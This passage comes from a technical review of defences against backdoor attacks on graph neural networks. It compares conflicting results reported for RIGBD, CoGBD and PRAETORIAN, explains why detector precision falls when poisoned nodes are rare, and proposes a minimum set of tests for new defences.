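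RIGBD would then either succeed or fail almost completely in each run. DPGBA's ASR on Cora fits this pattern. Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 94.35% without RIGBD and 75.48% with it, which is exactly four fifths as high. That is the average one would expect if RIGBD had stopped the attack in one run and failed in the other four. This may be a coincidence, and only the results of the individual runs could show whether it is.

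RIGBD seems to have had another problem on PubMed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its clean accuracy there was 78% to 80%, between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points below the undefended model's. In Pan and Chen's tests of attacks with injected nodes, the difference on PubMed was less than one point. RIGBD may have flagged clean nodes in Yang and colleagues' tests and trained the model to reject their correct labels.

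The success that Zhang and colleagues report against single-node triggers is hard to reconcile with RIGBD's printed formula, so their public code may differ from the formula. Anyone who rebuilt the method from the formula could then get worse results. This would fit the failures against GTA on OGB-arxiv and UGBA on PubMed, but not the ASR of 0% for UGBA on OGB-arxiv.

The other two papers also leave some doubt about their methods. CoGBD's formula for suspicion appears to have the wrong sign. PRAETORIAN's appendices give three as the number of nodes with other labels after which its search stops, but elsewhere give the default as two. These details would be easy to check in code, but neither paper's main text links to any.

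**Disagreements about other defences.** The three papers also disagree about older methods, even where the number of poisoned nodes was the same.

| Defence, attack and graph | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD, GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Prune, DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 90.5% | 0.2% | 90.9% |
| GNNGuard, UGBA, Flickr | 96.9% | 0% | 97.8% |

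Pan and Chen report the unusual result in the last two rows, so it would be wrong to accept their retest of RIGBD as reliable and dismiss the other. The trigger generators may have learned different triggers from the same graph, or the defences may have had different settings. The groups could test these explanations by exchanging their poisoned graphs. If Zhang and colleagues' code failed on Yang and colleagues' graphs at its default settings, the cause would be the triggers; if it worked, the cause would be the settings or the implementation.

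### When poisoned nodes are rare

Even when a detector has low error rates, most of the nodes it flags can be clean. If 100 of 10,000 nodes are poisoned, a detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the clean nodes will flag 95 poisoned nodes and 198 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

It flags 293 nodes, of which only 95 are poisoned, so an alarm is correct about 32% of the time. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the nodes is poisoned, the detector finds a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, its precision is

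$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

To reach 90% precision in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the clean nodes. If half of all nodes were poisoned, the original detector would have 98% precision. Tests that use a lot of poison, as Downer and colleagues' tests of explainers seem to do, can therefore make a detector look far better than it is.

Poison is even rarer in the usual tests of node classification. Yang and colleagues poisoned 40 of about 15,800 training nodes in PubMed (0.25%). At that rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 11%. PRAETORIAN averaged a much higher precision, 95% for target nodes over four attacks on PubMed, but this depended on its rule for where to cut the ranking. When its designers instead flagged the top 15% of nodes and the nodes attached to them, only 2% of the flagged targets were poisoned.

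False alarms may also affect some kinds of nodes more than others. Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN could wrongly flag well-connected nodes and those with rare patterns. In fraud detection, these might be large merchants or honest customers with unusual habits. Because these nodes are few, average accuracy could stay high despite such errors.

Most defenders do not know whether they have been attacked, so they also need to know how much harm a defence does when the graph is clean. CoGBD always flags a fixed share of nodes, so on a clean graph every flag is a false alarm. Even so, Pan and Chen found that it lowered accuracy on four clean graphs by at most 0.8 percentage points.

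### Other ways of training a model

The usual test also assumes that a GNN trains once, with labels, on a graph that doesn't change. But the graph does change for the continually learning models that *BadGCL* attacks. Strong purification damaged message passing in that setting, and a defender might also have to repeat the cleaning many times, so the losses could add up. For example, if each of ten rounds removed 3% of the remaining nodes, about a quarter of the original nodes would be gone.

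CP-GBA, an attack from October 2025, is designed to work across several learning paradigms, including some in which a model first learns from a graph without labels. RIGBD and PRAETORIAN infer the target class from the labels of suspicious nodes, so neither could defend that first stage without changes. They might still work at a later stage that uses labels, but testing them on ordinary supervised training cannot show whether they do.

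A 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences found inconsistent test conditions across the whole field, not just in work on graphs. Its own experiments used images, so they support the general warning about inconsistent testing but not any particular figure for GNNs.

### A minimum set of tests

The cases suggest that a new defence for node classification needs at least the following tests:

1. **Three kinds of trigger.** A structural trigger should only rewire existing nodes, with all features held fixed, even those normally computed from node degrees. A feature trigger should leave every edge alone. A mixed trigger should inject nodes with features of their own. To find out which part of the mixed trigger a defence stops, researchers could keep its edges but give the injected nodes features copied from ordinary nodes.
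2. **False and correct labels.** Each kind of trigger needs a version with false labels and a clean-label version.
3. **Several attack strengths.** The tests should include a small number of poisoned nodes, such as ten in Cora, and triggers with one link and with several links to the target.
4. **Two controls.** One attaches the same triggers to nodes classified by a model that never trained on poison. The other applies the defence to a graph without any poison.
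5. **Results that other researchers can interpret.** The ASR should exclude nodes from the target class. Papers should also report how many triggered nodes return to their correct label, how many flagged nodes are really poisoned, and the results of each run. Researchers should measure clean accuracy on a test graph without triggers as well.
6. **Settings chosen without the trigger.** The defender should use one procedure to choose the settings for all attacks, and this procedure should not depend on the ASR.
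7. **An adaptive attack by someone else.** The defence's designers should publish their code and poisoned graphs so that other researchers can try to break it.

Tests of watermark removal should also let the thief prune and fine-tune the model at many strengths, up to the point where it is no longer worth stealing. The owner should fix the secret queries and the threshold for claiming ownership before the tests begin.
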